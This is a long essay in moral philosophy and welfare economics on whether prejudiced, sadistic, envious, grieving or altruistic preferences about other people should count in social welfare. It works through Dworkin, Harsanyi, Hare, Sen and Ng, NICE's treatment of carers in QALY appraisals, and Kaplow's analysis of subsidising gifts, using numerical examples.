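An election cannot filter preferences in this way, because a ballot does not record the voter's motives. Suppose a town votes 60 to 40 for segregation, and 25 of the 60 voted for it out of contempt alone. Without those votes, segregation would have lost 40 to 35.

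Dworkin proposed using rights as the filter. Some questions, such as what people may say or whom they may sleep with, are likely to provoke external preferences. If we know enough about a society to predict that these preferences would probably decide the outcome, we can give individuals a right that overrides the majority's decision. Rights then do some of the filtering that Goodin wanted done before anyone turned to rights. Dworkin's argument provides no right where external preferences are unlikely to decide the outcome. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a claimed freedom to agree to work more than ten hours a day. Dworkin saw no reason to think that external preferences lay behind the limit on working hours, so he denied that this right existed.

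Hart found it strange that, if rights exist only to block prejudice, people lose them as their society becomes more tolerant. He also pointed out that the argument gives people no rights against a tyrant who does not claim to follow the majority or serve the general welfare. Dworkin said that blocking prejudice was only one possible basis for rights. This answers the objection about tyrants, but the other bases still have to be found.

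Hart's last objection is that personal preferences can threaten freedom too. People may want to silence a speaker because they fear for their own prosperity or safety, and Dworkin's filter would let those preferences through. The filter is enough in the law school case, because without the townspeople's fondness for X, Y wins the place by 12 to 10. But suppose being free to speak is worth 500 to a dissident, and each of a thousand shopkeepers would lose 1 in trade because of what the dissident says. The shopkeepers have no opinion about how the dissident should live, so the filter keeps their preferences, and they win by 1,000 to 500. Hart concluded that some freedoms matter too much to depend on any count of preferences, and that the case for them must rest on their importance in people's lives.

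## The sadist and the hostile majority: preferences for other people's harm

Hart's shopkeepers wanted the dissident silenced only to get their trade back, but some people want others to suffer, or to be gone, for its own sake. Bernard Williams, arguing against utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart), imagined a society whose majority is so prejudiced against a small minority that it finds even knowing they are there "very disagreeable". If the minority is small enough and the prejudice strong enough, adding up utilities may favour removing the minority. Williams asked whether the discomfort of prejudiced people should count at all.

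Amartya Sen made a similar objection to welfarism, the view that society should rank outcomes only by people's utility levels. In an example that Chang retells, a poor person gains at a rich person's expense in one of two ways. Suppose the poor person starts with 4 units of utility and the rich person with 10. A tax could move them to 7 and 8. The government could instead let the poor person torture the rich one, and the pleasure and pain could also move them to 7 and 8. Both changes raise the total from 14 to 15 and produce the same utility levels, so a welfarist must call them equally good.

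A planner who adds up private utilities could distinguish the torture from the tax. The torture leaves the torturer's private utility at 4 and lowers the total from 14 to 12, while the tax raises the total to 15. The torturer could object that his pleasure is his own experience, just as Elena's happiness when Dev plays well is hers. To leave it out, the planner has to consider where the pleasure comes from, which welfarism forbids.

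### A thousand to one

Suppose each hostile person gains 1 unit of utility from an expulsion and each victim loses 1,000. The expulsion then raises total utility whenever there are more than 1,000 hostile people for every victim. In a city with 600,000 hostile residents and a minority of 500, the hostile residents gain 600,000 units in total and the victims lose 500,000. Even mild hostility can produce this result if enough people share it.

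If an official uneasy about this counted hostile gains at a tenth of their size, the expulsion would fail in the city, with gains of 60,000 against losses of 500,000. But it would still pass wherever there were more than 10,000 hostile people per victim. In a country with 60 million hostile people and a minority of 5,000, for example, the discounted gains are 6 million and the losses 5 million. If hostile gains count at a fraction d, the threshold is 1,000/d hostile people per victim, which is finite for any d above zero. For this reason, Chang wants to exclude such preferences rather than discount them.

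In these examples, a larger minority is safer because each hostile person gains one unit from being rid of the whole group, whatever its size. Under the linear formula for overall utility, each hostile person's gain instead grows with the victims' suffering. If each hostile person gives each victim's private utility a weight of −0.001, then each gains one unit for every 1,000 units the victims lose. With H hostile people, and leaving aside anyone who cares about the victims, each victim's effective weight is 1 − 0.001H. This weight is negative when there are more than 1,000 hostile people, however many victims there are.

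### Hare's fantastic cases

In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, the philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that hostile preferences count. He held that making a moral judgement means imagining oneself in the place of each person affected, with that person's desires. He treated ideals as a kind of desire. The person judging must set aside their own ideals while judging, and then count them alongside everyone else's. A Nazi's ideals therefore count too, and if his desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, then on Hare's view it ought to be satisfied. Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire was that intense.

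He gave a similar answer about sadists. The victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, the sadist can often find a substitute pleasure or even a cure, and letting sadists act on their desires does enormous damage to everyone else. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that we recoil from sadists because, in our universe, they invariably do harm.

Hare also offered an explanation for why the examples trouble people anyway. Parents have to teach children moral principles simple enough to use under stress, which he called level-1 principles. Level-2 thinking is how someone with unlimited time and complete knowledge would reason about a specific case. An archangel who could think this way would still raise ordinary children to feel revulsion at cruelty, because that revulsion would guide them correctly in almost every situation they would meet. Hare concluded that this revulsion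 is no evidence about cases that nobody will ever meet.

Chang answers that the Nazi case doesn't require fantastically intense preferences, because a large enough number of Nazis would have the same effect. Hare apparently thought that the required ratio of Nazis to victims would also border on fantasy. He added that it is better to steer institutions towards getting people to give up harmful desires. But if the majority's hatred turned out to be incurable, we would still oppose genocide. Chang also points out that Hare shows only that our intuitions might mislead us in strange cases, not that unhurried reflection would overrule our intuition against genocide.

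The more damaging reply is that ordinary prejudice can change the outcome of close decisions. Suppose a town is considering a hostel for refugees. It would benefit the refugees by 500 and harm the neighbours by 480 through noise and parking, so it passes. But if 300 residents across town who will never see the hostel each lose 0.1 because they dislike having refugees nearby, the total harm rises to 510 and the hostel fails. Chang raises the same problem about racist support for segregation, xenophobic support for trade barriers and homophobic support for discriminatory laws.

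The US Supreme Court faced a similar case in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984). It held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child on the ground that her new husband was of another race. The Court conceded that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but said that the law "cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

Hare could reply that officials should follow a level-1 principle of ignoring prejudice, since they would probably misuse any permission to weigh it. But on his theory such a principle is justified by its results, which include the satisfaction of prejudiced people. An official who knew for certain that the 300 residents tipped the balance against the hostel would have to think that approving it was a mistake, even though the habit that led to the approval was useful.

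### What Harsanyi excluded

John Harsanyi was as committed a utilitarian as Hare, but he refused to count malicious preferences in social welfare. He had spent seven months in a forced labour camp after a pro-Nazi government took power in Hungary in 1944 (Weymark, *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*).

In his 1977 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences, which guide their everyday behaviour, from the moral preferences they have when trying to be impartial. His category of personal preferences is wider than Dworkin's because it includes the extra weight that people give to their families and friends over strangers. He built social utility, the total he thought society should maximise, from everyone's personal preferences.

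Harsanyi corrected people's preferences in two ways before adding them up. He first replaced their actual preferences with their true ones, meaning those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He saw that this would not be enough, because a calm and well-informed person can still be a sadist. He therefore also removed all clearly antisocial preferences, "such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

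Harsanyi argued that all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards X may oblige me to help X, but it can't oblige me to help X hurt Y out of sheer malice. In his view, a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", and the hostile part "has no claim for a hearing" when society defines what it should maximise.

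Harsanyi knew that he had no general rule for sorting preferences. In a footnote he mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had argued that we need to respect only people's legitimate interests. Nelson's principle would exclude malicious preferences as a special case, but Nelson had offered no clear criterion of legitimacy. Harsanyi thought that finding one would be a major step forward for utilitarianism.

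Harsanyi later excluded much more. In *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), written for a book about Hare's work, he pointed out that, if there are enough Nazis for every Jew, a utilitarian who counts Nazi preferences must conclude that killing all the Jews would maximise social utility. According to Chang, he also sided with Dworkin there, holding that utilitarianism, by its own nature, gives reason to leave out every external preference, kind or hostile.

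In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi wrote that social utility should leave out preferences about remote parts of the universe "together with all other external preferences". He cited one of his 1986 essays, so he had probably taken this view by then. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, reports that an article Harsanyi published in 1995 repeats the rule and applies it to kind preferences as well as hostile ones.

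Harsanyi probably excluded external preferences because of Dworkin's argument that counting them gives some people's interests more weight than others'. The arithmetic about Nazis can't have been his reason, since he had already excluded their malice in 1977. Ng also presumes that Harsanyi was trying to avoid counting the same welfare more than once.

The 1977 argument does not support the wider rule. Goodwill towards Elena gives me no reason to help her hurt someone, but it gives me good reason to help her help her brother. Harsanyi's test excludes preferences that conflict with goodwill towards others. Elena's love for Dev is partial, whereas the goodwill behind utilitarianism is general, but favouring a brother conflicts with that goodwill no more than favouring oneself does. Harsanyi always counted wishes of the second kind, such as Elena's wish for her own dinner. To exclude her concern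 for Dev, he needed the separate premise that everyone's life should get the same weight in the sum.

The wider rule is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. In the 1992 paper, Harsanyi rejected the old idea that utility is just happiness, mainly because it leaves no room for truly altruistic action. He thought parents make sacrifices for their children's sake and not for their own pleasure, and he listed being a good parent among people's basic desires. Concern for one's children is therefore part of a parent's utility, but the wider rule excludes it from social utility, which is supposed to be made up of individual utilities.

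Williams had already criticised this kind of filter. He thought that a utilitarian who ignores every project that refers to other people's happiness is left with purely egoistic desires, plus the utilitarian's own general aim of satisfying them. He also thought that utilitarians who claim to be neutral about what makes people happy should find out what does. But he saw that a strict utilitarian who did so would have to count "the satisfactions of the destructive agent" as benefits.

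Ng agrees with Harsanyi about detached concern but thinks that the feelings we have because of other people's lives, such as a mother's grief for her child, should count. On that reasoning, a bigot's distress at having certain neighbours would seem to count too.

### The criminal's gain

Economists who study crime have had a similar dispute over whether an offender's gain reduces the social cost of a crime. The answer affects how much a society should spend on prevention. Suppose a thief gains 40 from stealing a bicycle, its owner loses 100, and a patrol costing 80 would prevent the theft. The theft costs society 60 if the thief's gain counts and 100 if it doesn't, so the patrol is worthwhile only if the gain is excluded.

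Chang cites several economists who would ignore or reduce the gain. George Stigler suggested in 1970 that an offender's pleasure or profit is not a gain to society if society has branded it illicit. Robert Cooter suggested that analysts may exclude illicit benefits, and Alvin Klevorick that they may discount the criminal's gain. Richard Posner criticised utilitarians for assigning value to envy and cruelty just because people get satisfaction from them. In a 1987 book, Steven Shavell suggested that the pleasure of battering someone might not belong in social welfare. By 2000 he had moved in the opposite direction to Harsanyi, arguing with Louis Kaplow that all preferences should count and that the sadist's gain would be smaller than what others lose.

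The batterer wants someone to suffer, while the thief wants a bicycle and would be just as happy with one that nobody owned. Harsanyi's 1977 argument gives a reason to exclude the batterer's gain from social welfare but not the thief's, which is a self-regarding benefit that happens to harm someone else.

Stigler's suggestion covers both, but it relies on society having already decided which gains are illicit, so an economist cannot easily use the calculation to decide what the law should forbid. Suppose a lost hiker survives a blizzard by breaking a window to get into an empty cabin. If gains from unlawful acts count for nothing, the analysis includes only the broken window. Discounting the gain, as Klevorick suggested, at least allows a large benefit to outweigh a small harm. But it brings back the threshold problem for sadistic crimes, because the enjoyment of enough spectators at an assault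 could still outweigh the harm to the victim.

### Envy, inequality and indignation

Harsanyi's list of preferences to exclude includes envy, but Hare counted envy as a cost. He gave two main reasons why utilitarians should favour fairly equal distributions. An extra pound matters less to people the more they have, and inequality tends to produce "envy, hatred and malice", which make people miserable. Suppose a firm gives one manager a raise worth 50 to her, and 100 colleagues each lose 1 through envy. Hare would count a net loss of 50, while Harsanyi would leave out the envy and count a net gain of 50.

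Some of what looks like envy is concern about one's own life. Harsanyi's 1992 paper lists social status among the things people want for themselves. A colleague who minds that the manager now outranks him has therefore lost something he wanted for himself, while one who simply hates to see her do well has an antisocial preference. Both will oppose the raise, and both will probably tell an analyst who asks that it is unfair.

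A dislike of inequality is harder to classify. Wanting top incomes to fall so that the poor can have more is a kind preference about the poor. But a woman might be glad to hear that a fire had destroyed a rich man's yacht, even though nobody gained from it, because the gap between rich and poor had narrowed. In the formula, her weight on his private utility is negative, like a malicious person's, and her reason for it does not appear. Yet she may bear him no ill will, and she might feel the same if the yacht were hers.

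Her preference doesn't fit either of Harsanyi's categories. It is hardly a personal preference, because it isn't about her own life or people close to her. It isn't a moral preference either, because he defined those as giving equal weight to everyone's interests.

Harsanyi's list also includes resentment, although people who resent an injustice often have good reason to. Someone who has lost her savings to a swindler wants the money back, which is a self-regarding preference, but she probably also wants the swindler to suffer. Harsanyi's argument is about people who want to hurt others out of "sheer" sadism, ill will or malice, so it may leave room for counting the desire to see a wrongdoer punished. But if righteous anger counts, the hostile majority will call its hatred righteous anger, and its members may sincerely believe that the minority has committed terrible crimes.

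Harsanyi's correction for factual errors deals with some of this, because people would not be angry about crimes they knew had never happened. Williams suggested that a utilitarian could ignore any pain people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. His rule would exclude the racist's discomfort but not the sadist's pleasure, since the sadist need not hold any such views. The economist Peter Hammond would count self-interested preferences and "good" ones, using ethical criteria to identify the good ones. That would count the victim's anger and exclude the mob's, but the planner would need to know what is right before adding up preferences.

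### One copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

Sen's best-known example shows another drawback of excluding preferences about other people's lives. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. Prude would rather not read it, and Lewd would like to. But the thought of Lewd enjoying it upsets Prude so much that he would rather read it himself. Lewd would enjoy Prude's embarrassment so much that he would rather let Prude have the book. The numbers below are illustrative but fit their preferences. The first three columns count only how each feels about reading the book himself, and the last three also count how each feels about the other reading it.

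| Who reads it | Prude, own reading | Lewd, own reading | Total | Prude, everything | Lewd, everything | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lewd | 0 | 2 | 2 | −5 | 2 | −3 |
| Prude | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

Sen assumed that a liberal society lets each person decide what he reads. Lewd wants to read the book, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. Prude does not want to read it, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle, which says that what everyone prefers is better, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. Each outcome is therefore worse than another, and society has no best choice. Sen concluded that liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle, and that society should sometimes set the principle aside.

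Ignoring meddlesome preferences removes the circle. If only the men's feelings about their own reading count, both are better off when Lewd reads the book than when Prude does, and Lewd reading it has the highest total. But when all their preferences count, each man would be 3 units better off if Prude read it instead.

Harsanyi's 1977 rule could give a third answer. It would exclude Lewd's pleasure in Prude's embarrassment because that pleasure is mildly malicious. Prude's distress may be moral disapproval rather than ill will, in which case it would still count. The total would then be −3 if Lewd reads the book, −2 if Prude does and 0 if nobody does, so the best outcome would be for nobody to read it.

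Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights by agreement. If each man does as he likes, Lewd reads the book, but both would gladly sign a contract under which Prude reads it instead. Chang defends this solution. He thinks a liberal should not stop two adults from making a bargain that harms nobody, even if their motives are unattractive.

Sen objected that Gibbard always sacrifices personal rights and never the Pareto principle. Chang replied that Prude and Lewd each put their own meddlesome preferences ahead of their own personal ones, and that nobody else's preferences override theirs. Sen also doubted that Lewd could make sure Prude really read the book, but this problem of enforcement doesn't settle whether the bargain would be good.

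Sen's last reply was that a man might refuse the bargain because he believes in minding his own business, even if it would make both parties happier. A society that respected his refusal would then choose an outcome in which both were less happy. Chang thinks the Pareto principle loses its moral force here, because it gives no reason to press a benefit on a supposed beneficiary who turns it down.

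Gibbard's solution does not help a hostile majority, because the minority would never agree to its own expulsion. Chang therefore proposes that planners respect whatever everyone prefers and leave out external preferences when people disagree. This is his answer to Kaplow and Shavell, who argue that any standard other than people's utility will sometimes make everyone worse off.

He concedes that this combination breaks some of the conditions theorists often impose on a social welfare function, though he thinks those conditions are too strict. One consequence is that a small change in Prude's distress can reverse the planner's choice. Suppose one of the two men will read the book, and the planner must choose which. If Lewd's reading it would cause Prude 2.01 units of distress, both men prefer that Prude reads it, and the planner agrees. If it would cause him 1.99 units, the men disagree,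 so the planner counts only personal preferences. Lewd then gets the book, because his personal utility from reading it is 2 and Prude's is −2.

Harsanyi's exclusions also conflict with unanimity, which he had made an axiom of his aggregation theorem. In the 1977 essay, the axiom applies to personal preferences, which include both malice and affection. Suppose two feuding neighbours each give the other's private utility a weight of −2. A lawsuit would lower each neighbour's private utility by 1 unit but give each 2 units of satisfaction at the other's loss, so both want it. The 1977 rule counts only the losses in private utility and rejects the lawsuit, while Gibbard would let them sue. Under the wider rule, Harsanyi would also have to reject the plan in which Carla and Elena each gave up a unit so that Dev could gain 1.8, although all three wanted it and none wished anyone harm.

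## A death that many people mourn: grief as against detached concern

Ng thought that Harsanyi's wider rule against external preferences should not exclude grief. Suppose S and M are the same age and equally capable, and one of them, chosen by lot, has to die. S is single and has no close friends. M has many close relatives who love her and will suffer greatly if she dies. Ng expected most people to hope that M survives.

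Hoping for M can look like the favouritism that got X the place at law school. Ng answered that counting the relatives' suffering is not double counting, because M would lose her life and her relatives would lose part of their own happiness. The total would include each loss once.

### Minding and concerning

Ng distinguished "minding" (affective altruism) from "concerning" (non-affective altruism). People mind about others if others' fortunes change their own happiness, as when someone feels bad knowing that people are suffering in Africa. People are concerned for others, in Ng's sense, if others' happiness influences their choices beyond any effect on their own happiness.

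He wrote w_i for a person's welfare, meaning happiness, and u_i for the utility that represents their preferences. Minding is the effect of another person's welfare, w_j, on w_i, and concerning is the effect of w_j on u_i with w_i held fixed. Welfare in this sense includes the relatives' grief, which private utility leaves out, but not detached concern, which overall utility includes.

Minding and concern usually occur together. Suppose a father gives up a holiday worth 10 units of happiness to pay for his daughter's training, and her delight makes him 7 units happier. If he knew this in advance and still paid, minding explains 7 units of his sacrifice and concern for her must explain the other 3.

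Some economists told Ng that this cannot happen, because anyone who chooses a sacrifice must be happier for it. He replied with a thought experiment. The Devil gives a woman two seconds to press button A or button B. If she presses A, she lives in Bliss with 1,000 trillion units of happiness, and everyone else goes to hell with minus 1,000 trillion each. If she presses B, she has 999 trillion units and everyone else has 100 trillion. If she presses neither, everyone goes to hell.

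Ng designed the case so that making the choice would not itself affect the chooser's happiness. She will forget this world after the two seconds, she will never hear from the others, and she will be too busy finding the right button to feel much. So A is certain to make her happier. Ng thought that most people would still press B, and that he would do so without hesitation. For anyone still tempted by A, he increased her happiness under B to 999.999999 trillion.

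The case shows that a person can intelligibly prefer an outcome in which they are less happy. It is weaker evidence of how often people have such preferences, since readers give up nothing by saying they would press B and may enjoy saying it. Ng thought that minding was stronger and more common than concerning.

### Counting one person one and a half times

Ng used a table to show why detached concern should not count in the total. Person 1 cares only about his own welfare, so u_1 = w_1. Person 2 also cares about Person 1's welfare, so u_2 = w_2 + 0.5w_1.

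| State | w_1 | w_2 | Total welfare | u_1 | u_2 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

Suppose z is impossible and society must choose between x and y. Total welfare is higher in x (9 against 8), but total utility is higher in y (11 against 10). The rankings differ because total utility equals 1.5w_1 + w_2. Moving from x to y raises person 1's welfare by four units and lowers person 2's by five. This is a net loss of 1 if both count equally, but a net gain of 1 if person 1's four units count as six.

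Ng thought that x was clearly better. The worse-off person has 2 units of welfare in both states, while the better-off person has 7 in x and 6 in y. Any rule that ignores who is who and counts higher welfare as better therefore ranks x above y, however much it favours the worse-off. The total of welfares also already includes all of person 1's welfare, so person 2's concern for him adds nothing to it.

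Person 2 prefers x to y, by 8 to 5, but her concern for person 1 weakens that preference enough that society chooses y. Someone who thinks society should satisfy preferences could accept this, since a generous person often does object less than a selfish one. Ng's table will not persuade someone with that view, but it shows that counting a kind person's concern can produce an outcome she would have voted against.

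Ng used the example of parents to answer the argument that person 1 deserves the extra weight because two people care about his welfare and only one cares about hers. Society usually lets parents choose for the whole family because they care enough about their children, but it intervenes in cases of gross neglect. It intervenes to make the children's welfare count as much as the parents', not more.

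He concluded that a planner should count grief and leave out detached concern. His reason for leaving it out does not apply to those whose welfare is missing from the total, such as the seabirds in Alaska.

### Informed preferences or happiness

Ng drew a larger conclusion about what the total should consist of. Harsanyi built the total from people's true preferences, meaning their preferences corrected for factual errors. He later called these informed preferences. If Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A, his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also disregarded spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands or a taste people talk themselves into because it is fashionable.

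Ng agreed with these corrections but thought that anyone who accepts them should go further and count only happiness. He thought the effects on the hand-washer's happiness explain why curing him would be good but denying him water before the cure would be bad. He also imagined a woman who learns that a box in her office contains a photograph of a soldier raping her mother. She still cannot resist looking, although it will only distress her. Her preference is informed, but a colleague who takes the box away does her a kindness. Ng added that if future computers had preferences but no feelings, their preferences would not matter morally.

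Harsanyi had several reasons for thinking that people want more than happiness. They want real success and love, and would not settle for only believing they had them, even if they could never tell the difference. They want to accomplish something worthwhile. Their pleasures often depend on what they already want, as when fans enjoy a victory because they wanted their team to win. He also mentioned Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred to suffer and think clearly.

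Harsanyi's main objection to happiness theory is that it leaves no room for true altruism. This objection applies to the claim that people always pursue their own happiness, which Ng devised the two-button example to refute. Ng held only that a planner should add up people's happiness, so the objection does not apply to his view.

The fool's paradise is a harder case for Ng. Suppose M's relatives live abroad, and after her death an official sends them forged letters in her name for the rest of their lives. They never grieve, so Ng's total would include no grief, and his reason for hoping that M survives would disappear. Harsanyi could say that the relatives have lost what they wanted, which was M, not letters. But Harsanyi's wider rule would then exclude that loss from social utility because it concerns someone else's life. Ng could object to the forgery on practical grounds, since he wanted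 governments to keep useful principles in everyday politics. He would still have to say that a forgery nobody discovered did the relatives no harm.

### The claim of the person nobody mourns

Ng's distinction explains why grief should count, but people whom others love still get extra weight. Suppose S would live another 30 years and M another 25, and each year is worth 1 unit. If ten of M's relatives would each lose 1 unit through grief, M's total is 35 and S's is 30, and S ranks lower because nobody would grieve for her. Even if person 2's concern in the table were part of her own happiness, person 1's effective weight would still be 1.5.

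Ng's best reply is that the relatives' suffering is as real as any other. If M's death would infect ten people with a painful disease, few would object to counting their pain. Ng thought a mother's sorrow at her child's death could be worse than starvation. S can still say that whether she lives should not depend on how many friends she has made.

In Ng's example, however, drawing lots decides who dies. Someone can hope that the draw spares M and still object to a doctor who spares her without drawing lots. Ng also accepted that, in practice, planners may have to disregard many feelings about other people's lives because counting them is difficult or has bad side effects.

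### Carers in health appraisals

Health agencies face a version of this question when they decide which treatments to fund. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year at half that quality counts as 0.5. According to its *Modular updates*, NICE has raised the cost it normally accepts to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

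Pennington (2026), in *Carers' health-related quality of life in NICE guidance*, reviewed how NICE treats people other than patients. Its manual allows analysts to include health effects on carers "when relevant". According to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health*, companies must show that the condition has a "substantial effect" on carers. In practice, committees have mostly included carers for childhood and rare diseases, dementia and multiple sclerosis, although there is evidence that cancer affects carers too.

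NICE prefers to measure carers' quality of life with the EQ-5D questionnaire, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A carer who is exhausted or miserable gets a lower score, but wanting the patient to recover does not lower the score unless the carer also feels worse. The questionnaire therefore captures some of what Ng called minding and none of what he called concerning.

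The figures can be rough. In its draft guidance on lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, the committee counted 1.8 carers per patient and took their quality of life from a study of 1,483 carers in France, Germany and Britain. Pennington could not find the 1.8 figure in the publication cited for it, and other papers suggest the study included only each patient's main carer. For birch bark extract, a treatment for a disease that causes severe skin wounds, the committee accepted half a carer per patient in the mildest stages and 1.78 in the worst, which is the average number of parents in a household.

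Researchers have also estimated how much relatives' quality of life changes with the patient's. A study of families affected by meningitis implies that when the patient gains 1 QALY, a relative gains about 0.16 QALYs. With one such relative, the patient's effective weight is 1.16. Sweden's agency for pricing medicines has suggested a standard rate of 0.5, which would give a weight of 1.5, as in Ng's table. The agency acknowledged that the 0.5 was not based on measurements.

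### When saving the patient counts as a loss

Counting carers can even make it look worse to keep a patient alive. Suppose a drug gives a very ill man two more years at a quality of 0.5, which is 1 QALY. His wife's quality of life is 0.7 while she looks after him and would be 0.8 if she were not a carer. Analysts have several ways to include her:

- They can subtract her shortfall of 0.1 for each extra year, which lowers the total to 0.8 QALYs.
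- They can add her whole 0.7 for as long as he lives, which raises the total to 2.4. This treats her as if she died when he did.
- They can compare her quality of life with its level in the worst stage of his disease, as the lecanemab committee preferred. If he spends the two years in that stage, she adds nothing and the total stays at 1.

At £30,000 per QALY, the drug is worth £24,000, £72,000 or £30,000, depending only on how the analyst treats his wife.

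Health economists call the result of subtracting her shortfall the carer QALY trap. The blog Healthcare Economist reports that in two NICE appraisals, counting carers reduced the QALYs from a life-extending treatment and contributed to the finding that it was not cost-effective. In the example, the wife's quality of life returns to 0.8 as soon as her husband dies. The calculation includes the effect on her happiness of the strain of caring for him, but leaves out her grief.

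Including grief may not change much, because extending a life usually postpones grief instead of preventing it. Sweden's agency gave this as one reason for leaving bereavement out. The same point also weakens M's case, since any relatives who outlive her will mourn her eventually. Her survival gives them more years of her company and a later, perhaps gentler, loss.

Pennington found seven studies that measured the quality of life of bereaved people. In her own study of British households, she and her colleagues found that people who had been caring for the person who died lost 0.028 on the quality scale in the first year, while others in the household lost 0.038. Neither loss lasted beyond two years. Studies of parents who had lost a child generally found larger and longer-lasting effects. Among 256 British parents bereaved around the time of birth, quality of life was 26 per cent below that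 of the general population in the first six months and still 5 per cent below after ten years. Part of that gap may have existed before the death, because the study compared the parents with population averages rather than similar parents.

Pennington recommends that NICE include bereavement when parents lose a child, but not when adults lose another adult they were caring for. On the British household figures, grief would add little to M's claim. If ten relatives each lost 0.038 QALYs a year for the first two years, their total loss would be about 0.77 QALYs, much less than the 10 units assumed earlier. S would then have the stronger claim if she could expect ten more months of healthy life than M. But a health questionnaire may miss much of what mourners lose, because someone can be free of pain and able to work and still find life much emptier.

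### Patients without families

The objection that counting carers favours patients with families applies differently to NICE, because NICE decides about groups of patients with a disease, not individuals. A man with Alzheimer's disease and no relatives would get the same access to lecanemab as anyone else, and the calculation would credit him with 1.8 carers. The advantage goes to diseases whose patients tend to have more carers. Suppose two drugs cost the same and each gives the patient 1 QALY. If one treats a disease in which 1.8 carers per patient each gain 0.1 QALYs, its total is 1.18, and it looks 18 per cent better value than the other drug, whose patients mostly live alone.

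Sweden's agency counts no more than one relative per patient, partly to avoid favouring diseases whose patients have more relatives. When Pennington and colleagues reviewed national rules in 2022, Australia and New Zealand excluded carers from the main analysis. Pennington reports that NICE has not considered the distributional effects of counting carers in its appraisals, and recommends more research on them. In 2026 NICE started work on new guidance about when and how to count carers.

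Another problem is that money spent on a new drug is no longer available for other treatments, some of which also relieve carers. An analyst who counts the carers helped by the new drug but ignores the carers who lose out elsewhere makes the same mistake as the naive analyst in the case of Alice and Bob. Two NICE committees declined to include carers partly for this reason. Pennington suggests counting them only when there is evidence that the effect on them is larger than average.

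NICE also gives extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions, because it believes the public wants this. Some committees have pointed out that part of the public's support may come from sympathy with the families of severely ill patients. If so, adding the families' own losses would count those losses twice.

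## A parent's gift to a child: tax policy when the giver's concern is counted

A health questionnaire can measure a carer's exhaustion, but much of what parents feel for their children is visible only in what they give. Governments tax some gifts and subsidise others, and the best rate can depend on whether the giver's concern counts towards social welfare.

Suppose a parent has $150 and a child has nothing. Each has logarithmic private utility, so an extra dollar is worth 1/c to someone with c dollars to spend. The parent gives the child's private utility half the weight of their own, and the child cares only about itself. If the parent gives g dollars, the parent's overall utility is

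ln(150 − g) + 0.5 ln(g).

The parent gives until another dollar is worth as much kept as given, which happens when 1/(150 − g) = 0.5/g. The solution is g = 50, so the parent gives $50 and keeps $100.

A planner who adds private utilities maximises ln(150 − g) + ln(g) and gives the parent and child $75 each. A planner who adds overall utilities counts ln(g) for the child and another 0.5 ln(g) for the parent, so the total is ln(150 − g) + 1.5 ln(g). This total is highest when 1/(150 − g) = 1.5/g, which gives the child $90 and the parent $60.

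The child ends up richer than the parent because the parent's love raises the child's effective weight to 1.5, while the parent's weight stays at 1. If the child loved the parent as much in return, both weights would be 1.5 and this planner would also give each of them $75.

### A benefit the giver only partly counts

Both planners want the parent to give more than the $50 the parent chooses. At $50, another dollar would raise the child's utility by 0.02 and lower the parent's private utility by 0.01. The parent counts the child's gain at half weight, so it only equals the loss, and the parent gives no more. A planner who adds private utilities counts the full gain of 0.02 against the loss of 0.01. A planner who adds overall utilities counts a gain of 0.03 against the same loss, because the parent's concern adds 0.01 to the child's 0.02.

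Louis Kaplow, who with Steven Shavell would count every preference, used this gap to argue for subsidizing gifts. *A Note on Subsidizing Gifts* (Kaplow 1994) treats the gap as a kind of externality, an effect on someone else that the person deciding leaves out. In the model, the donor gives the recipient's utility a weight of A. Society adds the recipient's own utility to the donor's overall utility, which already includes that concern, so it gives the recipient's utility a weight of 1 + A. The best subsidy therefore covers 1/(1 + A) of each gift, or two-thirds when A is 0.5.

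An equal tax on everyone pays for the subsidy, and each parent takes that tax as given. In the example, the parent spends $45 on the gift, the government adds $90, and parent and child then pay $45 each in tax. This leaves the parent with $60 and the child with $90. The parent does not want to give more, because another dollar for the child costs 33 cents, and at these amounts the parent values those 33 cents exactly as much as half the child's gain from the dollar.

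Kaplow prefers a subsidy to a compulsory transfer because the government doesn't know who cares about whom. Bargaining between parent and child can't replace the subsidy, because if the child paid the parent to give more, the payment would undo the gift.

In a footnote, Kaplow works out what happens if social welfare leaves out the donor's altruistic satisfaction. The best subsidy is then 1 − A, which is half of each gift in the example and brings about the $75 split. With other values of A, the two treatments can disagree about more than the size of the subsidy:

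| Parent's weight on the child | Child gets without a subsidy | Best for private utilities | Best subsidy | Best for overall utilities | Best subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $75 | 50% | $90 | 67% |
| 1 | $75 | $75 | none | $100 | 50% |
| 1.5 | $90 | $75 | a 50% tax | $107 | 40% |

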